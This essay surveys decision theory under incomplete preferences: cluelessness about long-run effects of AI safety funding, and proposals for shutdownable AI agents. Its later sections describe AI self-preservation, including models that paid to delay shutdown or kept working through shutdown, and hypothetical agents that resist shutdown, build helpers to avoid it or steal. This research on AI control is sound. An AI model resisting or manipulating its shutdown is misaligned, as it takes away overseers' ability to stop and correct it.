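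Wilkinson uses a simpler gamble with the same defect, the Aquila game, in which a gain and a loss of the same size are always equally likely. It has no weak expectation, because averaging many plays never narrows the spread. With or without Meacham's way of lining up outcomes, relative expectations can compare saving a life today with doing nothing if the distant future is equally uncertain either way, but they can't compare two policies that give humanity different chances of surviving to play the game.

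Wilkinson's own proposal is to cut equal amounts of probability from the best and worst ends of a gamble, calculate the expected value of what remains, and take the limit as the amount cut goes to zero. This values the Aquila game at zero and agrees with weak expectations wherever they exist, but it violates independence. Wilkinson defends cutting equal amounts by arguing that no other way of cutting consistently values a symmetrical gamble at its midpoint. Goodsell (2025), in *Symmetries of Value*, examines the related principle that swapping all gains and losses should reverse every ranking. The swap leaves the Aquila game unchanged, so under this principle the game must be either equal in value to getting nothing or incomparable with it.

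If good futures are more likely than bad ones, Wilkinson's repair has the more radical consequence that any increase in the chance of survival, however small, is worth more than any finite benefit to people alive now. The same reasoning would justify paying any price to play the St Petersburg game. Someone who rejects this conclusion could assume a limit on the future's value, which would make the expected value finite. The answer would then depend heavily on where the limit is set, as it does in the capped St Petersburg game.

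## Choosing projects whose consequences cannot all be listed

Unlike someone facing Wilkinson's gambles on the future, a funder choosing between an AI safety project and some other project has no list of the possible outcomes and their probabilities. If the funder cares equally about everyone the grant might ever affect, the comparison has to cover how AI develops, whose values shape the centuries after that, and events nobody has thought of yet. Some writers conclude that such a funder has no grounds for preferring either project.

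### Simple and complex cluelessness

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman objected to consequentialism, the view that consequences alone make an act right or wrong, because we know almost nothing about those consequences. Even an ordinary act like giving a stranger directions changes who meets whom that day and so, eventually, who is born, and those people could do great good or great harm.

Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that effects like these need not trouble us. We have no more reason to expect a tyrant to be born if we stop for the stranger than if we walk on, so we can treat the two possibilities as equally likely, and they drop out of the comparison. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

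In complex cluelessness, we have some reason to think that one option's unforeseeable effects tend to be much better than the other's, and some reason to think the reverse, but we can't tell how to weigh these reasons. For example, research on keeping AI systems under control could prevent a disaster and draw more people into safety work, but it could also speed up AI development or make companies complacent. We have no grounds for thinking that these reasons balance, whereas the two tyrants are interchangeable as far as we know.

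*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that this distinction fails, which would make cluelessness a bigger problem than Greaves believes. Friederich explains the distinction using David Lewis's idea of sensitive causation, in which the cause would not have produced its effect if circumstances had been slightly different. Greaves suggests funding projects that aim at the long-term future from the start, but Friederich lists ways in which these can backfire, for example by drawing attention to a dangerous technology.

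In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Andreas Mogensen combined the problem with imprecise credences. Suppose, for illustration, that a donation for malaria nets saves one life and also changes the chance of human extinction by an unknown amount, anywhere from a one-in-a-trillion decrease to a one-in-a-trillion increase. If the future would otherwise contain 100 trillion lives, the indirect effect lies between 100 lives saved and 100 lost, and the total between 101 saved and 99 lost. The donation is better than doing nothing under some functions in the credal set and worse under others, so maximality permits either. An online critique, *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, argues that even this understates our uncertainty.

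### Why overlapping ranges are not enough

This kind of argument is easy to misapply because the ranges for two projects can overlap even when one is clearly better. Suppose project X is worth between −5 and 8, depending on how we value its consequences. Project Y is worth exactly 1 more than X under every valuation. Project Z does well under the valuations where X does badly.

| Valuation | X | Y | Z | Y minus X | Z minus X |
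|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least favourable to X | −5 | −4 | 9 | 1 | 14 |
| Most favourable to X | 8 | 9 | −4 | 1 | −12 |

Y and Z both range from −4 to 9, and both ranges overlap X's. Yet Y is better than X, while neither Z nor X ranks above the other. To compare two projects, we have to subtract their values under each valuation and then check whether the sign of the difference varies.

A funder may be able to rank projects even when the total value of each is uncertain. For example, two versions of a safety project may share most of their uncertain effects and differ only in how much they waste on administration.

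A project can pass the same test against doing nothing without passing it against another project. Suppose one project is always worth between 1 and 2 more than doing nothing, and another is worth between 10 less and 20 more than doing nothing. The funder should prefer the first project to doing nothing, but need not prefer it to the second.

### DiGiovanni's argument

Anthony DiGiovanni developed the most detailed version of the argument in a series of online posts in 2025. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni 2026) restates it as three premises.

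The normative premise is that preferring A to B for the sake of everyone affected is justified only if we expect, in some loose sense, that an idealised version of ourselves who could add up all the possible consequences would give A the higher expected value. It isn't enough that A follows a sensible-looking rule of thumb.

According to the conceptual premise, we can't have this expectation if we understand the consequences too coarsely. "A misaligned AI takes over" describes a vast number of possible worlds, some much better than others. Another outcome is a catch-all for every possibility we haven't considered. DiGiovanni represents our beliefs by a set of probability functions over more detailed versions of these outcomes, and counts A as better than B only if A has the higher expected value under every function. Choosing one function, or going with a best guess, would be arbitrary.

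The empirical premise is that our understanding is this coarse for every pair of actions. DiGiovanni gives two main reasons. First, we know little about what the catch-all contains, and we may tend to discover the possibilities that interest us, which may not be typical. Second, the possibilities we do know about remain vague however finely we divide them.

Past reversals support this premise. Early warnings about advanced AI may have encouraged people to found the companies now building it. Telling people that farmed animals are intelligent may lead them to eat smaller animals in larger numbers.

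It follows that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer one action to another. DiGiovanni does not conclude that nothing matters, because honesty and compassion can still guide a choice when total consequences can't.

#### A safety project that could help or harm

DiGiovanni illustrates the argument with work on controlling AI systems. In the first three futures below, someone's values become permanent and their civilisation spreads into space. The units of value are arbitrary.

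| Future | Change in its probability | Its value |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI in control | −0.02 to 0.01 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent humans in control | −0.005 to 0.01 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent humans in control | Whatever makes the changes add up to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Anything else | −0.021 to 0.026 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

The project's effect is the sum, over all possible futures, of each future's value multiplied by how much the project changes its probability. This directly measures the difference between doing the project and doing nothing, so it avoids the mistake about overlapping ranges.

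Suppose the project lowers the probability of control by misaligned AI by 0.02, and raises the probability of control by benevolent humans by 0.01, of control by malevolent humans by 0.001 and of everything else by 0.009. If these four futures are worth 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0 respectively, expected value changes by −0.014 + 0.02 − 0.0002 + 0 = 0.0058. If the benevolent future is worth only 0.2, the change is −0.0122. The change is zero when the benevolent future is worth 1.42, about twice as much as the future under misaligned AI.

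Being sure which futures are better would not be enough to tell whether a project does good or harm overall either. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, a project moves 10 percentage points of probability from misaligned AI to benevolent humans and 1 percentage point from misaligned AI to malevolent humans. If the benevolent future is better than the AI future by 1, and the AI future is better than the malevolent one by 20, the project does harm overall, since it changes expected value by 0.1 × 1 − 0.01 × 20 = −0.1.

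DiGiovanni calls the ranges in the table wild guesses. They show how the sign could vary, but not that a careful funder must consider every value in them. Greaves and William MacAskill are much more confident. They doubt that any reasonable set of probability functions includes one under which AI safety work saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks this greatly understates how such work could backfire.

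### Acting on a best guess

DiGiovanni accepts that the funder has to choose something, but denies that this gives them an impartial reason for either option. This answers the objection that the funder should follow their best guess because they have to choose. Similarly, the person choosing between law and the clarinet had to take a job, but that didn't give them a reason to prefer either career. DiGiovanni also rejects the money-pump argument for complete preferences, arguing that separability is less plausible than the normative premise.

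Gregory Lewis argues that intuitions about large decisions are at least slightly better than chance, as they are in geopolitical forecasting. DiGiovanni replies that forecasts about wars depend on familiar social forces, while the long-run effects of AI policy may depend on mechanisms nobody has thought of. Even forecasters with excellent records give estimates of AI risk that differ by several orders of magnitude.

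An intuition can carry some information without settling the choice. Suppose the funder's probability that a project does more good than harm ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, and that a favourable hunch is 1.1 times as likely if the project does more good than harm as if it doesn't. After a favourable hunch, the range is about 0.109 to 0.908, which still includes 0.5. A funder who started at exactly 0.5 would move to about 0.524 and could act on that. Lewis's point about better-than-chance intuitions therefore helps only if the funder should have started with a precise probability, or at least a much narrower range.

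DiGiovanni makes a similar point by applying the sweetening test to evidence, in this case the number of signatures on an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Someone with no idea whether a pause would reduce the risk should still have no idea after the number rises from 34,000 to 40,000.

Another objection is that the argument proves too much. We don't have complete models of everyday decisions either, and a sandwich could be deadly for a reason we haven't imagined. DiGiovanni answers that we understand sandwiches well and have a long record of eating them safely, so reasonable ways of filling in the details lead to the same conclusion. The record is the stronger defence, because nobody can inspect what they are unaware of, about sandwiches or about AI. But the record covers only the effects on the person eating. DiGiovanni thinks we are probably clueless at present about the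 total consequences of any two actions.

That includes comparing an act of cruelty with a gift to charity. Mogensen and the philosopher Richard Chappell suggest that we should reject any argument that rules out such an obvious difference. DiGiovanni replies that nobody can perceive total consequences directly, so an intuition about them is only as good as our grounds for believing it. Other moral reasons still forbid the cruelty. An unconvinced critic still has to say which premise is false, and the answer affects which projects to fund. Rejecting the normative premise may favour projects with near-term benefits. Accepting it and relying on best guesses means looking for the project that does best after weighing even very speculative effects.

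### Whether unknown effects cancel out

MacAskill proposes treating unpredictable harms and benefits as equal in expectation and judging projects by the effects we can estimate. DiGiovanni objects that discovering a new possible effect would upset this symmetry. For example, a funder might learn that campaigning for the welfare of AI systems could help misaligned systems win human sympathy and take control. This should affect what the funder expects of the possibilities still undiscovered, and the arguments for more optimism about them are unlikely to balance the arguments for more pessimism exactly.

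Robi Rahman replied in a comment on DiGiovanni's summary that if a discovery shows which way our estimates are biased, we should correct them and act on the result. DiGiovanni answered that a discovery suggests corrections in several directions, and that the net correction is unclear.

Someone with precise probabilities can expect today that good and bad surprises will balance, and still revise their estimate when one arrives. The loss of symmetry after a discovery therefore does not by itself refute MacAskill. DiGiovanni's objection also depends on the claim that nothing determines how large the revision should be.

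*A case for ignoring unawareness* recommends favouring simple, robust arguments on pragmatic grounds. DiGiovanni thinks that this works only if the complicated effects are small or cancel out, and that, given our unawareness, we have no reason to expect either.

### What to believe after a discovery

Economists have developed formal rules for revising beliefs after a discovery. Ordinary Bayesian updating can't do this alone, because it only moves probability among states already on the list. The best-known alternative comes from Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*. One of their axioms says that the agent's ranking of lotteries does not depend on which acts are under consideration. In the notation of *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019), their rule is

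π₁(E)/π₁(F) = π₀(E)/π₀(F),

where π₀ and π₁ are the agent's probabilities before and after the discovery, and E and F are any two events the agent already knew about. If E was twice as likely as F, it remains twice as likely.

Suppose a funder has considered three possible results of a safety project and then discovers that the project might make AI companies complacent. The table shows two ways to revise the probabilities, with illustrative numbers.

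| Result | Value | Before | New result given 10% | New result given 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents harm | 10 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Has no effect | 0 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Speeds up dangerous AI | −10 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Makes companies complacent | −20 | Not considered | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| **Expected value** | | **3** | **0.7** | **−8.5** |

Both revisions keep the old ratios, so the rule allows either. The project has a positive expected value if the new result's probability is below 3/23, or about 13%, and a negative one above that. The rule does not fix this probability, so it does not settle whether to fund the project.

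*Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) applies the rule to contracts in which one party can reveal possibilities that the other had not considered. It adds a condition called wariness, which requires the second party to give at least some of the new possibilities a positive probability, without specifying how much.

The fixed ratios are also open to doubt. After learning that companies relax when safety research succeeds, the funder might reasonably also worry more that the research will speed up dangerous AI. Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, allow for this. Agents in their model have a vague conception of the propositions they are unaware of, and they learn something about their own unawareness from a discovery, so it can change the relative likelihood of possibilities they already knew. *Unforeseen Evidence* gives a more general rule that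 combines new awareness with ordinary updating, so a discovery can also rule out some of the old states.

All of these revisions happen after the discovery, but the funder has to decide before it. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) describes later extensions by Karni and Vierø to agents who know they may be unaware of something. Such an agent can assign a probability to discovering an unknown consequence and a utility to the consequence itself. This makes expected utility usable under unawareness, but a funder still needs grounds for choosing those two numbers. DiGiovanni objects that any particular choice would be arbitrary.

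### Setting some effects aside

A funder might instead ignore the effects they can't assess, without assuming that these cancel out. Malaria nets clearly help people now, so if the distant effects give no usable reason either way, the funder can decide based on the near-term benefit. Jesse Clifton and others have developed this idea, which they call bracketing.

DiGiovanni objects that we can divide up the effects in many ways. A funder could count the lives saved now and set aside the distant future, or count only one possible future in which the donation raises the risk of extinction. They would donate in the first case but not in the second.

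One way to avoid this is to treat each person as a unit. In bottom-up bracketing, we assess how the choice affects each person, ignore the people for whom the effect is unclear, and add up the effects on everyone else. The result can conflict with a clear judgement about the total effect, as in this made-up choice between A and B.

| Person | A minus B, first valuation | A minus B, second valuation |
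|---|---|---|
| Ana | −1 | −1 |
| Ben | 10 | −5 |
| Cara | −5 | 10 |
| **Total** | **4** | **4** |

A is better in total under both valuations, but bottom-up bracketing recommends B because only Ana's result has a definite sign. Its defenders can reply that Ana has a complaint against A, while neither Ben nor Cara has a clear complaint against B.

An essay defending bottom-up bracketing shared second place in a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument, judged by Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). Mogensen questioned how to identify people who will exist only if the funder makes a particular choice. DiGiovanni thought the essay made bottom-up bracketing more plausible, but doubted that the method would guide action, because a donation to fight malaria probably helps some people in the far future and harms others.

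### Coin tosses and degrees of preference

The competition's 76 essays did not significantly change the judges' minds. In the winning essay, Thornley argued that DiGiovanni's conclusion does not follow from the premises. Suppose your probability for some proposition ranges from below 1% to above 99%. You can save 100 lives if it is true, save 100 lives if it is false, or save one life for certain. None of these options is better than another under every probability function you allow. But tossing a fair coin to choose between the first two saves 50 lives in expectation under every function, which is better than saving one. You therefore have an impartial reason to prefer the coin toss to saving one life for certain, so not all actions are incomparable.

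The orchestra job was worse than a coin toss for the same reason. Thornley derives from this a rule close to E-admissibility. It lets a funder pick one of their probability functions and maximise expected value with it.

In comments published in *Results*, Clifton said that being best under a single function is very thin support for an action. Continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one function and terrible under another, where the best option is to leave and campaign for a pause. Thornley's example refutes the claim that no action is ever preferable, but it doesn't settle whether a funder should support the safety project, because that project and its rival may each be best under some function.

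Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, rejects the requirement that every function rank two options the same way before one is preferred. Under that requirement, a single function with a different ranking can remove a preference that holds on all the others. Vinding argues that preferences should come in degrees, and one suggestion is to compare the midpoints of the two options' ranges.

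Clifton objected that adding the same background consequences to both options could reverse this ranking. Vinding gave an example with four probability functions:

| Function | A | B | Background | A with background | B with background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Midpoint of range** | **0** | **−1** | | **−1** | **0** |

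Adding the background doesn't change the difference between A and B under any of the functions, but it changes the midpoint rule's choice from A to B. Vinding thinks this may be defensible, because the funder is comparing expectations about total outcomes. But the rule makes the choice between two grants depend on events that neither grant affects.

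## A shutdown button: AI agents designed with incomplete preferences

The career chooser and the funder did not choose to have gaps in their preferences. Thornley, who proposed the policy that protected the fruit trader, wants to design AI agents with incomplete preferences so that they will let people switch them off.

An agent with almost any goal has some reason to avoid shutdown, because it can do more while running. The shutdown problem, which Nate Soares and colleagues posed in 2015, is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An agent with no preferences would easily meet the first two conditions, but it would not be useful.

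### Why complete preferences rarely leave an agent neutral

Thornley defines preference behaviourally, so an agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose each. The usual sweetening test distinguishes indifference from a preferential gap.

Suppose an agent earns money for its user. A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown. To be useful, the agent must prefer a long trajectory that earns $2 to an equally long one that earns $1. Now compare both with a short trajectory, in which someone presses the button early. Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*, proves that an agent with complete preferences can lack a preference between the short trajectory and at most one of the long ones:

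1. Suppose it lacks a preference between the short trajectory and the $1 one. Completeness rules out a gap, so it is indifferent. It prefers $2 to $1, so it also prefers the $2 trajectory to the short one.
2. Suppose instead that it lacks a preference between the short trajectory and the $2 one. It is again indifferent, so it prefers the short trajectory to the $1 one.

The same holds if we add long trajectories that earn $3, $4 and so on. The agent is neutral only about long trajectories with exactly the same utility as the short one. The agent has a reason to protect itself from the button if a long trajectory is worth more than the short one, and a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by misbehaving, if the long trajectory is worth less.

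Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem: An AI Engineering Puzzle for Decision Theorists* proves three more general theorems. The First Theorem shows that an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed, and an agent that prefers it to be pressed will try to cause that. The Second suggests that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The Third shows that an agent patient enough to be useful will make sacrifices now to influence the button later, and that the more patient it is, the more it will sacrifice.

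The theorems have other premises besides completeness. The First Theorem, for example, assumes that the agent reasons by backward induction and does not care about tampering with the button for its own sake. A safe agent has to violate at least one of the premises, so Thornley uses them as a guide to design and proposes to drop completeness.

### Preferences only between lives of the same length

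Under the proposal, the agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. It prefers a long trajectory that earns $3 to a long one that earns $2, and has a gap between either of them and any short trajectory. Unlike the career chooser's gap, which a large enough pay rise could close, this gap remains however much money a trajectory earns.

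Such an agent chooses at random between a short life and a long one. But outside training, an action rarely fixes when the agent will shut down and only changes the probabilities, so the random choice doesn't mean that the agent would resist shutdown half the time. For example, an agent writing a legal summary, which someone will score out of 10, might face the following choice.

| Option | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected score |
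|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the chances alone | 65% chance, score 3 | 35% chance, score 9 | 5.1 |
| Spend time on delaying shutdown | 25% chance, score 1 | 75% chance, score 7 | 5.5 |

An agent that maximises its expected score will delay shutdown. Thornley instead wants the agent to satisfy a condition called Neutrality. When two options leave the same shutdown times possible, and one is at least as good given each time and better given at least one, a neutral agent reliably chooses the better option, whatever the probabilities. It therefore leaves the chances alone, since doing so gives 3 instead of 1 if shutdown comes early and 9 instead of 7 if it comes late.

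Deriving neutrality from the gaps requires extra premises. The main one is that an agent with no preference between several results will not give anything up to make some of them more likely. For example, if an ice-cream seller spins a wheel to pick your flavour and you have no preference between the flavours, you won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. The premise is plausible whether the lack of preference is a gap or indifference.

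When one option is better given early shutdown and the other is better given late shutdown, Neutrality gives no answer. Thornley therefore derives a stronger rule, on which the agent chooses X over Y whenever

*u*₁(X₁) + *u*₂(X₂) + … > *u*₁(Y₁) + *u*₂(Y₂) + …,

where X₁ is what X yields if the agent shuts down at the first possible time, *u*₁ is the utility function for trajectories of that length, and so on. In the table, leaving the chances alone scores 3 + 9 = 12 and delaying shutdown scores 1 + 7 = 8. Designers can rescale the utility functions to give some shutdown times more weight than others.

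Under this rule, the agent maximises expected utility using fixed weights in place of its probabilities for each shutdown time. It behaves as if it were certain that it could not affect when it shuts down, though it needn't believe this. Its preferences are also complete over the options it would normally face, because each of those options leaves every shutdown time possible. The gaps in its preferences shape the agent during training, and the resulting agent is close to an ordinary utility maximiser.

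This design keeps the agent from resisting shutdown only if resisting would leave it worse off whatever the shutdown time. It usually would, because the agent could have spent the same effort on its task. But an agent that builds a paperclip factory in the most convenient place might build it on top of the button by accident. Having several independent buttons would guard against this.

A harder exception arises when survival would be evidence of the agent's power. Suppose a paperclip-making agent expects to make 1 clip by early shutdown and 3 by late shutdown if it cooperates. If it resists, it expects to make none by early shutdown but 10 by late shutdown, because an agent that resisted successfully would probably be powerful enough to make more clips. Under the stronger rule, the agent compares the totals, 4 and 10, and resists. One reply is that surviving after a feeble attempt would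 be even better evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting and would probably fail.

### Rewarding variety

To create the gaps, Thornley changes the reward that the agent receives in training. The agent plays the same task many times without remembering its earlier choices, and earns less for lengths it has already chosen often. In run number *i*, its reward is

λ^(*n* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*,

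where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, *n* is how often the agent has already chosen this length, *k* is the number of lengths available, *c* is its score, and *m* is the highest score possible at this length. Dividing by *m* means that a perfect short run earns as much as a perfect long one.

With two lengths, perfect scores and λ = 0.9, the first run earns 1. In the second run, repeating the length earns 0.95 and switching earns 1.05. An agent that always chooses the longer run therefore gets 0.95 the second time, while one that tosses a coin averages 1.00. The agent can't plan to alternate because it doesn't remember its earlier choice, so tossing a coin is the best it can do.

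Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested the method on simple agents that collect coins in gridworlds. These are small grids in which the agent moves one square at a time, and stepping on a certain square delays shutdown by a few moves. They used two measures:

- **Usefulness** is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose.
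- **Neutrality**, as a measurement, is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ*p* log₂ *p*. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, 0.72 if it splits them 80 to 20, and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

The agents learnt to be both useful and neutral. But they were tabular, storing a separate entry for each situation, so the experiment could not show whether the behaviour would carry over to new situations.

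Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, therefore trained neural networks and tested them on grids they had not seen. With an ordinary reward, two standard training algorithms both produced agents with neutrality of 0, and usefulness was 0.67 and 0.64. With the new reward, neutrality was 0.75 and 0.77, and usefulness rose to 0.74 for both. The ordinary agents had done better on the training grids, so Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the new agents from fitting those grids too closely.

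### Four language models

Cullen and colleagues also trained language models by asking them to choose when to shut down and how good a piece of work to deliver. An earlier version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reported scores of 1.00 on both measures for two models. In October 2026 the team found that the order of the options had produced part of its language-model results. It reran the experiments with larger models, shuffling the options and letting the models reason before answering.

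The revised *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports usefulness of at least 0.99 for every model. The first two columns below show neutrality on new kinds of task. The other columns show how often models gave something up to delay shutdown, in the test that the legal-summary gamble comes from. In the low-gain version, delaying shutdown raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points. "Ordinary" models had the same training but with a standard reward.

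| Model | Neutrality, ordinary | Neutrality, new reward | Paid to delay, ordinary | Paid to delay, new reward | Low gain, ordinary | Low gain, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 | 0.80 | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 | 0.76 | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 | 0.65 | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 | 0.88 | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

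All four models learnt to vary the length, but not equally well. With eight answers sampled per question, even a perfectly random chooser would average only about 0.90, so gpt-oss-20b came close to the maximum, while Granite 4.2 8B fell well short. The models varied the length even though the longer run could offer a much higher score, which a preferential gap requires and indifference between scores would rule out.

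The gambles matter more, because they resemble the choices a working agent would face. A neutral agent would never give anything up to delay shutdown, but these models still did so in about two thirds of cases or more on the main test. Training lowered that rate by 5 to 20 percentage points on the main test and by 17 to 27 on the low-gain test, so the models moved only part of the way from gaps to Neutrality.

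Added randomness probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. Random answers would pull the rates towards 50%, but two models fell below 50% on the low-gain test. The trained models also still changed the shutdown time in 95% to 100% of cases where this improved the work, and in only 3% to 8% of cases where it lowered both the expected score and the score at each shutdown time. However, the test measured only hypothetical choices, not whether a model would resist a real shutdown.

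### Whether the gaps would last

The threat of losing money through trades might push an agent to fill the gaps in its preferences, but the agent can avoid such losses by making a plan and keeping to it. Neutral agents face a more specific pressure. They violate the independence axiom, so they can want to restrict their own future choices.

Suppose a coin toss will decide whether an agent's last hour of work is worth $3 or nothing. The agent will have earned $2 before that hour. If the hour is worth nothing, the agent will certainly still be running to work it. If the hour is worth $3, there is an 80% chance that someone will already have shut the agent down. Before the toss, the agent could build a helper that would cut this chance to 20%. With or without the helper, the agent earns $2 if it is shut down early. But the helper raises average earnings given late shutdown from $2.50 to $3.33,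 because a larger share of late shutdowns then follow a valuable hour.

A neutral agent would therefore build the helper if it were free, even though it would not pay to resist shutdown after seeing the coin. Under the stronger rule with equal weights, it would build the helper at any price below about 42 cents. Designers can make such commitments expensive, but only if they anticipate them.

An agent might also create other agents that are not neutral. In a comment on the work, a defender of the proposal concedes that the gaps in the agent's preferences don't guarantee that this won't happen, but points out that exact copies would be neutral too and that building a different agent would require its own training process. A neutral agent also wouldn't give anything up to hide what it was doing, so people would have a good chance of noticing.

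It is also unclear whether training can instil the gaps firmly. If that is as hard as giving an agent the right goals, the gaps are a poor safeguard against wrong ones. Thornley expects it to be easier, because the length of a run is easy to measure and the condition is simple. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this by comparing how well different conditions carry over to new situations. They have not yet run an experiment in which an agent could modify itself.

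### What neutrality costs

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that neutrality makes agents much less useful than the official measure suggests. Suppose a gridworld offers one coin in a short game and 100 in a long one, which the agent can reach by stepping on the delay square. An ordinary agent collects 100 coins, while a neutral agent chooses the long game half the time and averages 50.5. Both score perfectly on usefulness because each collects every coin available in the game length it chose. The neutral agent's loss grows without limit as the long game offers more coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the everyday meaning of usefulness.

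Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will be better off not paying their taxes, whether or not they go to jail. This reasoning fails because not paying makes jail more likely. A defender can answer that the tax dodger prefers freedom to jail, whereas the neutral agent has no preference between a short life and a long one. That answer shows that the agent isn't being inconsistent, but it doesn't help the user, who would rather have the 100 coins.

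When shutdown times are uncertain, a neutral agent can still invest. Suppose it can take $1 now or $3 later, with a small chance of shutdown in between. The stronger rule with equal weights gives 1 + 1 = 2 for taking the dollar and 0 + 3 = 3 for waiting, so the agent waits. But the agent can also be reckless. Suppose it can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it is still running afterwards. The chance of early shutdown is 1% if it works honestly and 99% if it steals. The expected total is $100 for honest work and $3 for theft, but the neutral agent steals because theft yields a dollar more whether shutdown comes early or late.

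Thornley's defence is that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it to avoid stealing. This is an advantage over an agent that resists correction, if someone notices the theft and can repair the damage.

Thorstad also doubts that Thornley's First Theorem gives us enough reason to accept these drawbacks. A dog may prefer eating something foul to leaving it, but drop it when told to. An AI agent could likewise prefer to keep running but still stop when asked, either because it cares about what people want or because the request is evidence that continuing would be harmful. The theorem describes an agent that has received no such request and doesn't mind tampering with the button.

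The experimental evidence is mixed. Thorstad recounts a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which three of thirteen language models kept working through a shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% or less in two of them, but only to 72% in the third. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to carry out the shutdown. Thorstad's point is fair against confident predictions of catastrophe, but it makes safety depend on agents understanding requests and caring about them, a dependence that Thornley's design was meant to avoid.

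### People who can't choose between two answers

The assistance game is a formal model of the idea that a request is evidence. A robot can carry out a plan, do nothing, or defer to a person, who then allows the plan or switches the robot off. The robot has the same goal as the person but has to learn what that goal is.

Suppose the robot is certain that the plan is worth 10 to the person, who chooses wrongly 20% of the time. Acting is worth 10 and deferring only 8, so the robot acts. If it instead thinks the plan has a 60% chance of gaining 10 and a 40% chance of losing 10, acting is worth 2 and deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 4, so it defers.

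Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove the general pattern for a robot that learns from the person's stated preferences:

| | Robot certain of the person's utility | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Person never errs** | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
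| **Person sometimes errs** | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring can be optimal |

In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy choices to learn from, a robot that used a single best estimate of the person's utility never deferred, while robots that tracked their uncertainty often did. The results also assume that asking carries no penalty. If it does, a robot that is certain of the person's utility never defers, even to a person who makes no mistakes.

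Here the person, rather than the agent, has incomplete preferences. Companies commonly train language models by showing people two answers and asking which is better, with no option to say that the two are incomparable. Someone forced to choose like this between law and the clarinet might pick law one day and the clarinet the next. A robot that assumed the person had a single utility function would treat the reversal as an error. If it were also certain of its estimate of that function, it would never defer to the person, even though the person had made no mistake.

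Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people must be able to answer "incomparable", so that the robot can learn several utility functions. Suppose the robot could accept the law job for a person who would otherwise keep playing the clarinet. Accepting is better on the income function and worse on the music function, so neither accepting nor doing nothing is better on both functions than letting the person decide. Deferring is again undominated when the person is rational, but that only makes it permissible. Under maximality, the robot may also accept the job without asking. To make it ask, designers would need uncertainty or some further rule.

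### Putting shutdown first

Benavoli and colleagues add a further rule for shutdown, which is that if the person's preferences about the task and about shutdown are independent of each other, the robot's utility is the sum of a task part and a shutdown part. A fixed bonus for shutting down would apply even when nobody had asked the robot to shut down, so the bonus has to depend on the instruction. Even then, any finite bonus can be too small. For example, a robot that gets 100 for obeying will disobey when finishing the task is worth 150.

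They therefore rank options lexicographically, as a dictionary orders words. The robot compares options first by whether they obey the shutdown instruction, and considers the task only to break ties. Griffin called this trumping. It violates the continuity axiom because no amount of success at the task can make up for disobedience.

Lexical priority is simple when the robot knows which options count as obeying, but under uncertainty it can keep the robot from doing its task. If the robot ranks options first by their probability of obedience, a one-in-a-billion increase in that probability outweighs the whole task, so the robot might spend all its time checking that the button works. Designers could tell it to ignore tiny differences, but they would then have to decide how much risk of disobedience to accept for the sake of the task, which is the trade-off the priority was supposed to rule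 out.

The priority is also hard to learn from preference data, as Benavoli and colleagues admit. A finite number of choices can't be used to distinguish an infinite weight from a very large one. The robot also has to recognise every form of disobedience, including talking the user out of pressing the button. Thornley's agent only has to lack a preference about when it shuts down, so it doesn't need a concept of disobedience.

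## Language models asked to choose: is there one utility function?

Thornley's proposal relies on training to create gaps in an agent's preferences, so it matters what preferences language models have without that training. Researchers usually study this by repeatedly asking a model to choose between pairs of outcomes and checking whether a single ranking fits the answers. "Preference" here means a pattern in those answers, whatever produces it.

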